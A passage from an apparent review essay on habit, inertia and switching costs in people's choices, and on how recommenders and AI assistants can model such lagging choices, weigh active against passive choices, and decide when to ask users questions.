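The further conditions are also hard to meet on a real platform. A person must have seen enough different content to reveal all her interests, so the method can't discover an interest in gardening if the site has never shown her gardening content. What she sees must also not depend on when she visited before, and this condition would fail once the platform used her return visits to decide what to show her next.

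Lag creates another problem, because people can return out of habit. If the woman opens the app every evening after dinner whatever it shows her, the habit mostly raises μ and does little harm to the ranking. But if the habit formed around running videos and fades over months, the method will count its slow effect as usefulness. It would then recommend running videos because she finds the habit hard to lose. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addictive use, in which visits may have little to do with what people experience on the platform. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are positively correlated, so return visits may still be a better guide than clicks for users on average.

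Learning whether people keep returning also takes time. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform where new users join every period and others leave for good. In one simulation, a new algorithm greatly improves recommendations for the people who had the worst ones and makes them slightly worse for everyone else. In a one-period test, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the change looks like a success. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period but eventually settles about 3.5% below that level.

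### Paying people to use social media less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used an experiment with American smartphone users to measure how strongly past use affects later use. They recruited about 2,000 adults in spring 2020 and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

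| Period | Reduction caused by the payments (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 |
| Next three weeks | 12 |

After the payments stopped, about a third of the reduction in use remained for the next three weeks, and about a fifth for the three weeks after that. If use depended only on people's circumstances at the time, it should have returned to normal immediately.

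Allcott and colleagues explain this with a stock of past use, which increases people's demand. At the end of each three-week period, a share ρ of the stock and of that period's use carries over to the next. They estimate ρ from the reductions in the table:

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3.

About 70% of the habit stock disappears every three weeks. A habit like this would make people's use lag behind changed circumstances by weeks, not years. But people keep adding to the stock, so it still accounts for a lot of their use. The model predicts that average use would fall by 75 minutes a day without it.

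This is habit in the economists' sense, so people may really want the extra time it leads them to spend on social media. Allcott and colleagues list several possible causes, including automatic responses to cues, connections with friends that weaken without use, and things people learned during the break and later forgot. If people had discovered that they didn't miss social media, as some London commuters discovered a better route during the strike, the effect should have lasted. The effect faded, so a corrected belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

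Knowing about the habit didn't help people much. They predicted quite accurately how far their use would stay down after the payments ended, but they hardly cut back in the weeks before the payments began, although this would have made the later reduction easier. In the second half of those weeks, their response was 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account.

### Quick choices and biased rankings

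If automatic choices are a worse guide to what people want, a recommender that learns from those choices should give worse rankings. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* for bias towards people's own race and gender. Participants chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name the researchers had picked at random to suggest a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow timer, while others had five minutes and a timer that counted down in milliseconds.

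The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The table shows how much a recommendation from the participant's own group raised the chance that they chose a film, and how many places it moved the film up each algorithm's ranking.

| Participants | Condition | Effect on choices (percentage points) | Effect on ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
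| 981 Americans | Unrushed | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 981 Americans | Rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 753 white American men | Unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 753 white American men | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The results for the 981 Americans fit the theory. Those for the white men are harder to interpret, because neither effect on their choices was statistically significant and their rushed choices were no more biased than their unrushed ones. The algorithm trained on the rushed choices was still more biased than the one trained on the unrushed choices, so something other than a difference in the choices' average bias must have caused the gap. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm can magnify a small bias, because it averages away much of the other variation in people's choices and then turns small differences in predicted clicks into differences in rank.

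They also studied Facebook, where 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see posts from people near the top of their News Feed. Posts that users rated higher tended to rank higher, but posts by friends of the user's own race ranked higher than equally wanted posts by others. Posts by same-race friends in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with. The researchers found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

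The two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, so this comparison is only suggestive. Neither study covered old interests. But people are also more likely to act out of habit when they choose quickly, so a feed that learns from scrolling probably preserves old interests more than one that learns from slower decisions. People tend to look at the top of a list first. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes in a summary of this work that people reinforce a ranking when they act automatically on ranked offers.

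### Clicks meant to train the algorithm

Other clicks are deliberate. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player and gave them different descriptions of how its algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence the algorithms they used in everyday life. Some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many of them.

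This would help the woman escape running videos sooner. If she stopped clicking on them, gardening videos would make up half of her offers after about a year and a half instead of eight years. If she also clicked on every gardening video, it would take about 11 months. She would have to skip running videos that she would have enjoyed, so her clicks would be better evidence of what she wants the site to offer in future than of what she wants to watch at that moment.

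A deliberate click depends on what a user believes about the algorithm, and that belief can be outdated. If the site used to learn from likes and now learns mostly from viewing time, she might carefully like every gardening video while the videos about running that she leaves playing determine her feed.

### Exploration and resets

A platform can itself break the loop by offering things that a person's record doesn't suggest they would like. If the site offered the woman five gardening videos a week, she would click on about 12 of the first 20. Someone who clicked on only 20% of gardening videos would almost never click on that many, so the site would have clear evidence within four weeks. But the site doesn't know which topic to try. If it spread five offers a week across 50 topics, she would get one gardening video every ten weeks, and it would take nearly four years to offer her 20.

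Exploration can increase clicks in the long run. Suppose everyone clicks on 20% of videos about running, while a tenth of users click on 60% of videos about gardening and the rest click on none. Replacing one running video with a gardening video loses an average of 0.14 clicks per user, so a platform that considered only the immediate effect on clicks would never do it. But 6% of users click on the gardening video and so reveal their interest, and each of them gains an average of 0.4 clicks every time the site makes the same replacement again. These gains make up for the initial loss once each of these users has been shown about six more gardening videos.

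Another remedy is to delete the record of the woman's clicks. After a reset, the site might start by offering equal numbers of running and gardening videos. She would click on 10 running videos and 30 gardening videos in the first week, and gardening would get 75% of the offers in the second. But if she still clicked on 60% of running videos out of habit, and on only 20% of gardening videos, running would get 75% of the offers instead, and her old feed would soon be back. A reset removes the lag in the system but not the lag in her habits, and it also deletes the record of interests she still has.

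### Asking people what they want

People can also tell a platform about interests that their clicks don't show. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people control recommender systems in ordinary language, so the woman could ask for gardening videos even if she had never seen one on the site. A platform could also survey people about what they want to see, as Agan and colleagues did. Users' ratings predict behaviour less well than clicks do, but that isn't a good reason to ignore them, because a rating that reflects someone's current preference should be a bad predictor if their behaviour lags behind it. However, people may give ratings that make them look good.

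Controls work only if people use them, and the causes of lag also make people less likely to do so. Only about 5% of the people Allcott and colleagues recruited already used an app to limit their phone use. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app and used a survey to guide them through the process and encourage them to match their limits to the use they considered ideal. Setting limits was optional, but 89% set limits that would have reduced their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the experiment.

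The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits would have cut phone use by 53 minutes if people had kept to them, but most could override a limit, some only after a delay. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the phone. People were willing to give up $4.20, on average, for three weeks of access to the tool.

The tool and the payments brought people's use closer to what they called ideal, and people reported fewer signs of addiction. The effects on well-being were smaller. The payments raised an overall well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, while the tool's effect of 0.04 could have been chance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) compares these effects with those of two experiments in which people deactivated their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by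 0.09 standard deviations in a 2020 study by Allcott and others, and five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised it by about 0.05 in a 2025 study.

These experiments changed how much time people spent on social media, not what their feeds offered them, so they don't show whether people would be happier with a feed that matched their stated interests. Allcott and colleagues expect that the time limits would have had less effect without the guided survey. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed how strongly these apps hold people's attention.

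## Whether lagging choices should count as preferences

Suppose an observer has found out that the woman with the weekly grocery order would choose B if she thought about it. He still has to decide what to do with a year of orders from A. One answer is to discount them, for the following reason:

1. A system should serve what the person now wants.
2. A lagging choice does not show what the person now wants.
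3. So a system should give lagging choices little weight.

If "what the person now wants" means her current preference, premise 2 is true by definition, because a choice lags only if it differs from that preference. But this definition leaves out the trouble of switching, which people also care about. It also takes what she would choose today as the standard, and premise 1 is doubtful if she would choose on a whim or because she has given up on something better.

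### When staying is the right decision

A family has been with the same bank for 20 years. Another bank offers the same account with lower fees, but moving would mean changing a dozen regular payments and perhaps missing a mortgage instalment. If we ask the parents which bank they would rather have, they name the cheaper one, but if we ask whether they want to move, they say no. They mean both answers, because the first is only about the banks and the second also takes into account the trouble and risk of moving.

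An assistant that could move the payments itself would remove most of that effort, and the parents would then probably say yes to both questions. If the assistant had inferred from 20 years of loyalty that they liked their bank, it would never offer to move them. Switching would still take some effort, such as getting used to a new app.

It is hard to know how much of a switching cost is real. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and Mistakes*, point out that people may act as if switching would hurt them even when it wouldn't. Someone who stays in a worse health plan may hate paperwork, or may judge the other plans unfairly because they are unfamiliar. A poor family that doesn't move to a safer neighbourhood may overestimate the trouble of moving, but moving would also mean leaving its friends. Finding the cause of the lag doesn't settle whether it reflects a preference, because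 even inattention can be either an oversight or a sensible way to save effort.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, express this with two numbers. The as-if cost γ is how much changing would have to cost a person to explain her behaviour, and π is the share of γ that she would really suffer. If the new option is better by g, she changes only if g is greater than γ, but changing would make her better off whenever

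g > πγ.

Handel's estimate of $2,032 as the cost of switching health plans can serve as γ. A family that could save $500 by switching stays in its current plan. If π is above about a quarter, staying is the right decision, and if π is lower, the family is losing money for no good reason. The family's choices can't show which is true, because π doesn't affect them.

Whether lagging choices count as preferences can change which policy is best. Goldin and Reck studied pension contributions at an American company, assuming that employees choose well when they do choose. If the real burden of opting out was less than 8% of the as-if cost (about $160 for the median employee), the company should have made everyone choose. If it was more, the company should have set the default that the fewest people would reject. Some employees might well pay $160 to avoid reading about pensions, so the data don't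 settle which policy was better. An assistant that does all the work of switching has an easier problem, because the person avoids the burden whatever its size.

### Habits people want to keep

A widower still cooks his wife's recipes, in quantities for two. He may cook them because they were hers. If he would choose them again after careful thought, they are his current preference, though the quantities may still lag. A meal planner that describes meals only by ingredients and cooking time would miss this, and might classify the recipes as lagging because he lives alone and suggest something quicker. Alternatively, he may be sick of these dishes but not know how to make anything else.

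A former smoker still walks to work past the tobacconist, although another route is two minutes shorter. She chose this route to buy cigarettes and has kept to it out of habit. A navigation app that treated the route as a preference would keep sending her past a shop she is trying to avoid. The case for discounting the old choice is strong here, unless she has come to like the walk.

People may also keep a habit to save mental effort, as the students in Matysková and colleagues' experiment seemed to do. The woman with the grocery order may like not having to think about groceries on Sunday evenings. If so, she wants B's groceries and also wants to be left in peace. An assistant could give her both by making B her usual order, if she agreed. Asking her to compare prices every week would take away what she likes about the habit.

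### Passing preferences and shrunken ones

What people would choose now can depend on when they are asked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Both groups knew the snacks well, so more information would not have removed the difference.

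In another experiment they describe, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The woman might likewise value A more because she already has it, even if switching took no effort. Her answer could then depend on whether the observer asked her to give up A or to pick one of the two.

Infante and colleagues argue that there is often no fact about which of two such choices is the mistake. In their view, economists who try to work out what a person would choose without her errors imagine a perfectly rational agent inside her, and psychologists have no evidence of one. The definition of current preference is open to this criticism because it also describes a choice the person has not made. The criticism is weaker when the correction is a matter of fact, such as what B charges. Infante and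 colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical energy are probably making a mistake. The family with the expensive bank is in a similar position, if the two accounts are identical and we ignore the trouble of moving.

An old choice may even deserve more weight than a new one. Suppose a man sets up a monthly transfer to his savings after thinking hard about his retirement. Years later he has forgotten about the transfer, but if someone reminded him of it on a day when he saw an expensive bicycle, he would cancel it to buy the bicycle. The definition of current preference used here doesn't require self-control, so the transfer counts as a lagging choice. But an assistant that cancelled it would be acting on the man's mood that day and undoing a plan he had considered carefully.

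People in bad circumstances can also come to want less. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. He distinguished them from preferences that a person changes deliberately, as someone might by learning to enjoy a quieter life after an illness. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing the change.

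Imagine a man who sang in a choir for years until the evening bus stopped running. He now says he never cared much for singing. When the bus comes back, he stays at home, and he would still do so after careful thought. His choice matches his current preference, so it does not lag, but the preference itself may be left over from the years without a bus. A system that discarded his old records would lose the best evidence that he might enjoy the choir. Even with those records, it couldn't tell whether he lost interest because he couldn't get there or would have lost it anyway. It would be insulting to assume that he doesn't know his own mind, but the system could harmlessly mention that the bus is running again.

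### Setting aside suspect choices

An assistant can discount some choices without inventing a rational inner self by using only choices the person has actually made. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say that someone unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the woman can also use a third grocery service, C. She stays with A in ordinary weeks, registers with B when she is forced to choose, and never picks C. She then unambiguously chooses both A and B over C, but neither A nor B over the other. An assistant could rule out C but would have to leave open whether she prefers A or B.

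A single choice of B creates the conflict, regardless of the number of orders. Bernheim and Rangel consider resolving such conflicts in favor of the more frequent choice, but object that people may decide best under rare conditions.

To resolve more conflicts, they propose excluding choices a person made while misunderstanding her options. She may have looked at only a few of them, forgotten something relevant, wrongly predicted the results, or learned more slowly than the information allowed. In their example, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by his choice of x.

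If a simple test shows that the woman still thinks B charges $30 more, her Sunday orders are suspect in the same way. Once the observer discards them, only her choice of B is left, provided she knew the prices when she made it. The rule therefore works for choices that result from inattention or outdated beliefs, but it gives no reason to discard the decision of someone who knows B is better and stays with A because she hates forms.

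Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug use makes the brain misjudge rewards when familiar cues are present, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to preferences. On this view, we should infer the former smoker's preference from her decision at breakfast to avoid the tobacconist rather than from her buying a packet at the counter.

The main objection is that someone has to decide which choices are suspect. The company behind a shopping assistant, for example, could profit by dismissing every purchase from a competitor as inertia. Bernheim and Rangel would require evidence from outside the choices, such as a test of what the person knows or a brain scan. Without such evidence, they would provisionally treat a choice as suspect if reasonable people agree that it was probably a mistake. Anyone who disagreed could put the choice back and check whether the conclusions changed. They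 mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Nobody thinks these people want to be hit by a car. But Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone can't settle whether a plan or a later change of heart is the better guide, which is the problem with the man's savings.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, draws the line more narrowly. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She misremembers a yellow box of pears as holding bananas and chooses it over a red box of apples. An analyst may question her choice of box, because it rests on a false belief about the contents, but not her taste in fruit, however odd he finds it. Bernheim doubts that people have a complete set of preferences in their heads, and where well-informed choices still conflict, he accepts a range. If the same person priced a coffee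 mug at both $3.12 and $7.12, and both prices deserved respect, he would conclude only that the mug was worth somewhere between the two to her.

### People who choose the same under any default

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer preferences from people whose choice does not depend on the default. For example, an internet company might ask its customers to share their data and find that 40% share if they have to opt in, while 65% share and 35% refuse if they have to opt out. The 40% who opted in and the 35% who opted out all chose against the default. If the company assigned customers to the two policies at random, and no one rejects an option because it is the default, then 75% of customers would choose the same thing under either policy. Of these, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share.

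The other 25% follow the default, so their behaviour doesn't show what they want. Their choices are also the most likely to lag. Goldin and Reck examined how far one can generalise to such people, using data from a company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%, so 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The table shows what this implies for the other employees under different assumptions.

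| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They resemble the consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

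Groups with more consistent members were also keener to enrol, so the consistent employees probably differed from the rest. The estimates in the last two rows allow for this in different ways, and they differ by 15 percentage points for the people who follow the default. An assistant could use such a figure as a first guess about a passive user, but the guess would often be wrong.

The method also assumes that consistent people choose what they prefer. This assumption fails when their beliefs are outdated. If the woman thinks B is expensive, she will choose A whichever service is the default, and Goldin and Reck's method would count her as preferring A.

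### Readers who expect to forget

People who know they tend to let things run on can say in advance what they think of that tendency. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. They randomly varied whether the trial lasted two or four weeks and whether it was free or cost €0.99. They also varied whether it became a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, or ended unless the reader renewed. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month.

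Auto-renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%, while charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced it by only 9%. For several months after the trial, the auto-renewal group spent more days subscribed because people who had signed up were slow to leave, but the difference reversed after about a year. Over the whole study, which followed readers for 20 months after the trial, auto-renewal reduced the number who ever subscribed by 23%.

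Miller and colleagues estimated that inertia-prone subscribers who wanted to leave failed to cancel in about 85% of months. Suppose a reader has no use for the newspaper after a free trial and gets one chance to cancel before each payment. At that rate she would pay for five to six months on average, about €175 in total. A reader who knew this about herself would have good reason to refuse the trial. According to the researchers' model, 83 to 92% of inertia-prone readers knew this about themselves.

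This supports premise 2. Many readers evidently saw their future renewals as a danger to avoid, and the newspaper's records suggest they were right. Among readers who took the two-week €0.99 trial, just over half of those whose subscriptions renewed automatically never visited the site in the following two weeks, while 91% of those who actively renewed did. Some readers may have accepted auto-renewal knowing that they would probably forget to cancel, because the trial was worth the risk. That may make the contract fair, but staying subscribed through months in which they read nothing is still poor evidence that they want a newspaper.

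The experiment also shows that a system that learned only from subscribers would miss the most careful people, because they never sign up. The model implies that people who don't foresee their inertia could be up to five times as common among those who accept auto-renewal as among readers in general.

Foresight may not explain the whole drop. In the long run, the auto-renewal group also had fewer subscribers who were heavy readers, and they had little to fear from renewal. Miller and colleagues suspect that the offer itself put some of them off the newspaper. Their model also treats each reader prone to inertia as either fully aware of it or unaware, though real people are probably somewhere in between. Fewer than 1 in 200 readers ever subscribed, so the estimates may not apply to people deciding about something they need, such as health insurance.

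### The anti-paternalist case

These readers protected themselves once they knew the terms, which may give anti-paternalists some support. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes anti-paternalists as people who think findings about human error justify, at most, helping people choose better. He favours going further, with measures such as automatic enrolment that leave people free to refuse. For the grocery order, an anti-paternalist might let an assistant show the woman B's prices, but not let it move her to B after deciding that her loyalty to A was a mistake.

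There are good reasons for this restraint. Bernheim argues for deferring to people because their lives are their own and only they know how their experiences feel. The assistant may also be wrong about why she stays, just as a system could easily mistake the widower's devotion for inertia. If it quietly gives her orders less weight, she may not know there is anything to correct. A person used to software that second-guesses her may also get less practice deciding for herself.

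But any weight an assistant gives her old orders is a judgement about her. If it reorders from A every week, it is assuming that those orders still express what she wants. Anti-paternalists can accept that passive orders are weak evidence of what she likes and still insist that she should decide whether to switch. In that case, the assistant can tell her that B now seems to suit her better and offer to switch for her. If she has seen the prices and still says no, she has actively chosen A and doesn't need to give the assistant a reason.

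## Inference methods that allow for lag

An assistant will offer to move the woman to B only if it suspects that B now suits her better. A standard choice model fitted to her weekly orders from A would never give it reason to suspect this, but a model that allows for lag can. Using such a model takes none of her time because it only reinterprets existing records. If the records are inconclusive, the assistant can ask her, or try B in a way that is easy to undo.

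### One formula for active and passive choices

Inattention, switching costs and habit can all go into one choice model. Let g be the gap in A's favour, u(A) − u(B). After an order from A, the chance that the woman orders from A again is

P(A again) = (1 − λ) + λp,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = g + k + w × (h(A) − h(B)).

With probability 1 − λ she doesn't consider the choice, and her last order repeats. Otherwise she chooses A with probability p, which depends on her preference g, the switching cost k and the habit term. After an order from B, the chance of A is λp, and k counts against A instead of for it. When she has to choose with no default, λ is 1 and k is 0. If she may be remembering an old price for B, g should reflect the price she believes B charges, so the observer also needs evidence about her beliefs.

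The observer multiplies these probabilities over all her orders and looks for the values of g, k, λ and w that make the record most likely. Her ordinary orders can't settle all four, because different combinations can produce the same repeat rate. For example, she would repeat an order from A 90% of the time if λ were 0.5, k were 1, a fully formed habit had a weight of 1.4, and she preferred B by 1. To separate the four values, the observer needs situations that remove parts of the formula. The table assumes that she already knows B's prices.

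| Situation | What changes | Orders from A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | Nothing | 90% |
| A message makes her think about the choice | λ becomes 1 | 80% |
| She orders in a new setting | w becomes 0 | 75% |
| She has to choose, with no default | λ becomes 1, k becomes 0 | 60% |
| All of these at once | Only g remains | 27% |

No single intervention would reveal that she prefers B, because the other causes would still keep her with A. A test that works for one cause can therefore mislead when there are several.

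The rates in the top four rows determine all the unknowns. She leaves A 10% of the time in an ordinary week and 20% when something makes her think, so she normally thinks about it half the time. When the default is also removed, the log odds of choosing A fall from 1.4 to 0.4, so k is 1. In the new setting she leaves A 25% of the time, or 50% when she is attentive, so g + k is 0 and g is −1. The original log odds of 1.4 must therefore come from the habit.

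Measuring these rates takes a lot of data. A shop would need about 1,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 75% from one of 80%, and the result would describe the average customer rather than this particular customer.

Heiss and colleagues' Medicare model already combines attention with switching costs but has no habit trace. In machine learning, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in people's attention from their behaviour, but it concerns what people attend to while they plan, not whether they reconsider an old choice at all.

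### Giving active choices more weight

This kind of model automatically gives passive choices less weight. Suppose the observer knows that the woman either prefers A by 2.2, or prefers B by 1 but considers the question in only 13.7% of weeks. In both cases she repeats an order from A 90% of the time, so her repeat orders don't help the observer decide between the two explanations, but her active choices do.

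| Evidence | Probability if she likes A | Probability if she prefers B | Chance that she prefers B, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passive repeats of A | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| One active choice of A | 90% | 27% | 23% |
| One active choice of B | 10% | 73% | 88% |
| Two active choices of B | 1% | 53% | 98% |

A single active choice of B favours the second explanation by about 7 to 1, which would raise its probability from 50% to 88%. Twenty passive repeats of A afterwards would not change that probability. Weighting her choices by age alone would let those newer repeats outweigh the active choice.

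The observer can learn slightly more from passive orders if he knows how often she considers which service to use. If she does so in 13.7% of weeks, whichever service she prefers, she would repeat an order from A 99% of the time if she liked A and 90% if she preferred B. Ten repeats then favour A by 2.5 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than one active choice of A.

Active choices also go out of date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her circumstances have changed so much since she chose B that the choice is no evidence of what she wants now. The odds in favour of B then fall from 7:1 to 3:1.

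Software may also misjudge which choices are active. When a screen already has A selected, a user who taps "confirm" may not have thought about it, so her confirmation may be little better than an automatic renewal as evidence of her current preference. Changing the selection to B is strong evidence, because she almost certainly thought about it.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is useful only if the answer might change what the assistant does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the result the assistant expects after hearing the answer, minus the result it expects from acting now. Under the paper's rule, the assistant should ask only if this value exceeds c, the burden the question places on the user.

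Suppose again that one unit of utility is worth $10 a week to the woman. If she likes A, it is worth $22 a week more to her than B, and if she prefers B, it is worth $10 a week more than A. At even odds, the assistant should stay with A. Now suppose it asks her, and her answer is as reliable as an active choice. Following the answer would gain, on average,

0.5 × 0.73 × $10 − 0.5 × 0.10 × $22 = $2.55 a week.

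| Chance that she prefers B | Best action without asking | Value of one question, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay with A | $0 |
| 50% | Stay with A | $2.55 |
| 69% | Either | $4.30 |
| 88% | Switch to B | Almost $0 |

When the chance is 10%, asking her doesn't help, because the assistant should stay with A even if she says B. When it is 88%, the assistant should switch to B, and an answer of A would only lower the chance to 69%, where the two services are equally good choices.

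If a question costs her $3 in time and annoyance, asking every week at even odds would do more harm than good. But one answer may stay useful for many weeks, and over ten weeks it would be worth $25.50.

The best time to ask is when her circumstances visibly change. If the assistant initially sees a 10% chance that she prefers B and then learns that two people have moved into her house, its estimate might rise to 50%, and asking becomes worthwhile when it wasn't before. With a fixed schedule, such as a required renewal every six months, the assistant would often ask when nothing had changed.

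The rule fails if the assistant's choice model ignores lag. Under the plain softmax model, each order from A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 3.3, and ten orders multiply them by more than 170,000. The assistant would be so sure of her preference that it would never ask.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight task, the assistant saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. This resembles the grocery case, except that each user's preferences followed a fixed reward function and her choices did not lag.

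### What to ask, and whom

An assistant can resolve some uncertainty without the user's help. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) separates facts about the outside world, such as schedules, from the user's own intentions and preferences. An assistant should look up what B charges but ask the woman whether she still likes A's fruit. Under the paper's rules, the assistant should also ask about an expired preference when reusing it would have real consequences and it is unclear whether it still holds.

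Looking things up also saves her attention for other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents working on several tasks that all depend on one person. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves her free to help with the other tasks.

People differ in how much questioning they will accept. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions complained about memories that stayed active too long, such as a cold from weeks earlier. None objected to being asked before the companion used a memory, but the paper cautions that this doesn't mean they want to confirm every use. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort users choose to put in.

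Questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. For half the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week.

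| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations followed the preferences they had just given. But they were less likely to reject recommendations that broke a requirement. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The scenarios were invented, so people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

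A "yes" soon after a question may be a less active choice than it appears. If the assistant asks the woman which service she wants and then proposes a full basket, her approval is good evidence of which service she prefers but weaker evidence that she wants everything in the basket.

### Acting first and relying on corrections

An assistant can ask what the user wants, or act on its best guess and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its assistant generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers and corrections, and asks only if asking has the higher expected value. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth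 as many questions. When corrections took little effort, asking often had no advantage over acting, by the assistant's estimate.

A language model played the users in these tests, and it reviewed every action. Real people whose choices lag may not. Suppose the assistant moves the woman to B at even odds and can wait ten weeks for a correction. If she notices a mistake after one week, the expected result is

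0.5 × 10 × $10 − 0.5 × $22 = $39.

Now suppose that after the first week she has only a 13.7% chance of noticing each week. If the move was a mistake, she spends an average of 5.6 of the ten weeks with the wrong service, and the expected result becomes a loss of about $12. People who rarely reconsider have the most to gain from an assistant's help but are also the least likely to correct its mistakes.

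The assistant can limit the damage by taking actions that end on their own. It could fill a basket at B and show her the total without ordering. It could also suggest a one-week trial, keep her account with A open, and ask her to choose at the end. At even odds, the trial costs her $6 on average. If her choice afterwards is as reliable as before, the trial gains $2.55 a week and recovers that $6 within three weeks. A trial costs more than a question, but it also shows her B's current prices and quality, so it is more useful when her beliefs are out of date. B should not become the default if she says nothing after the trial, because her silence would then look like a preference for B.

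### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant can help someone find out what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In each round of the paper's version, the person suggests an option and the assistant chooses either that option or another. The person sees the reward, but the assistant sees only her suggestions.

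An assistant that always uses the option a person suggests most often can fail to find the best one. If A happens to do well at first, she suggests it, the assistant keeps choosing it, and neither finds out that B is better. Chan and colleagues proved that with some learners this can go on forever. They also proved that a small change fixes it if the person most often suggests whichever option has had the best average reward so far. The assistant retries every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion, so she gets enough experience of each option to suggest the best one.

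In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, an assistant that knew how the person learned helped all four kinds of learner that had room to improve. An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they wanted and made only random errors did worse than no assistant for every kind of learner except one.

In another version, the assistant chose in each round whether to act itself or let the person act. It learned to try the options on her behalf first, then watch what she chose, and finally choose for her. For the grocery order, that would mean arranging a few weeks with each service, letting her choose for a while, and then taking over.

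The method works only if the person responds to what she experiences. If the woman went back to A out of habit after the trial weeks, the assistant would wrongly conclude that she had tried B and disliked it. These simulations also keep the rewards fixed, so an assistant that explored less and less would eventually miss a change in her circumstances.

### How much a wrong model matters

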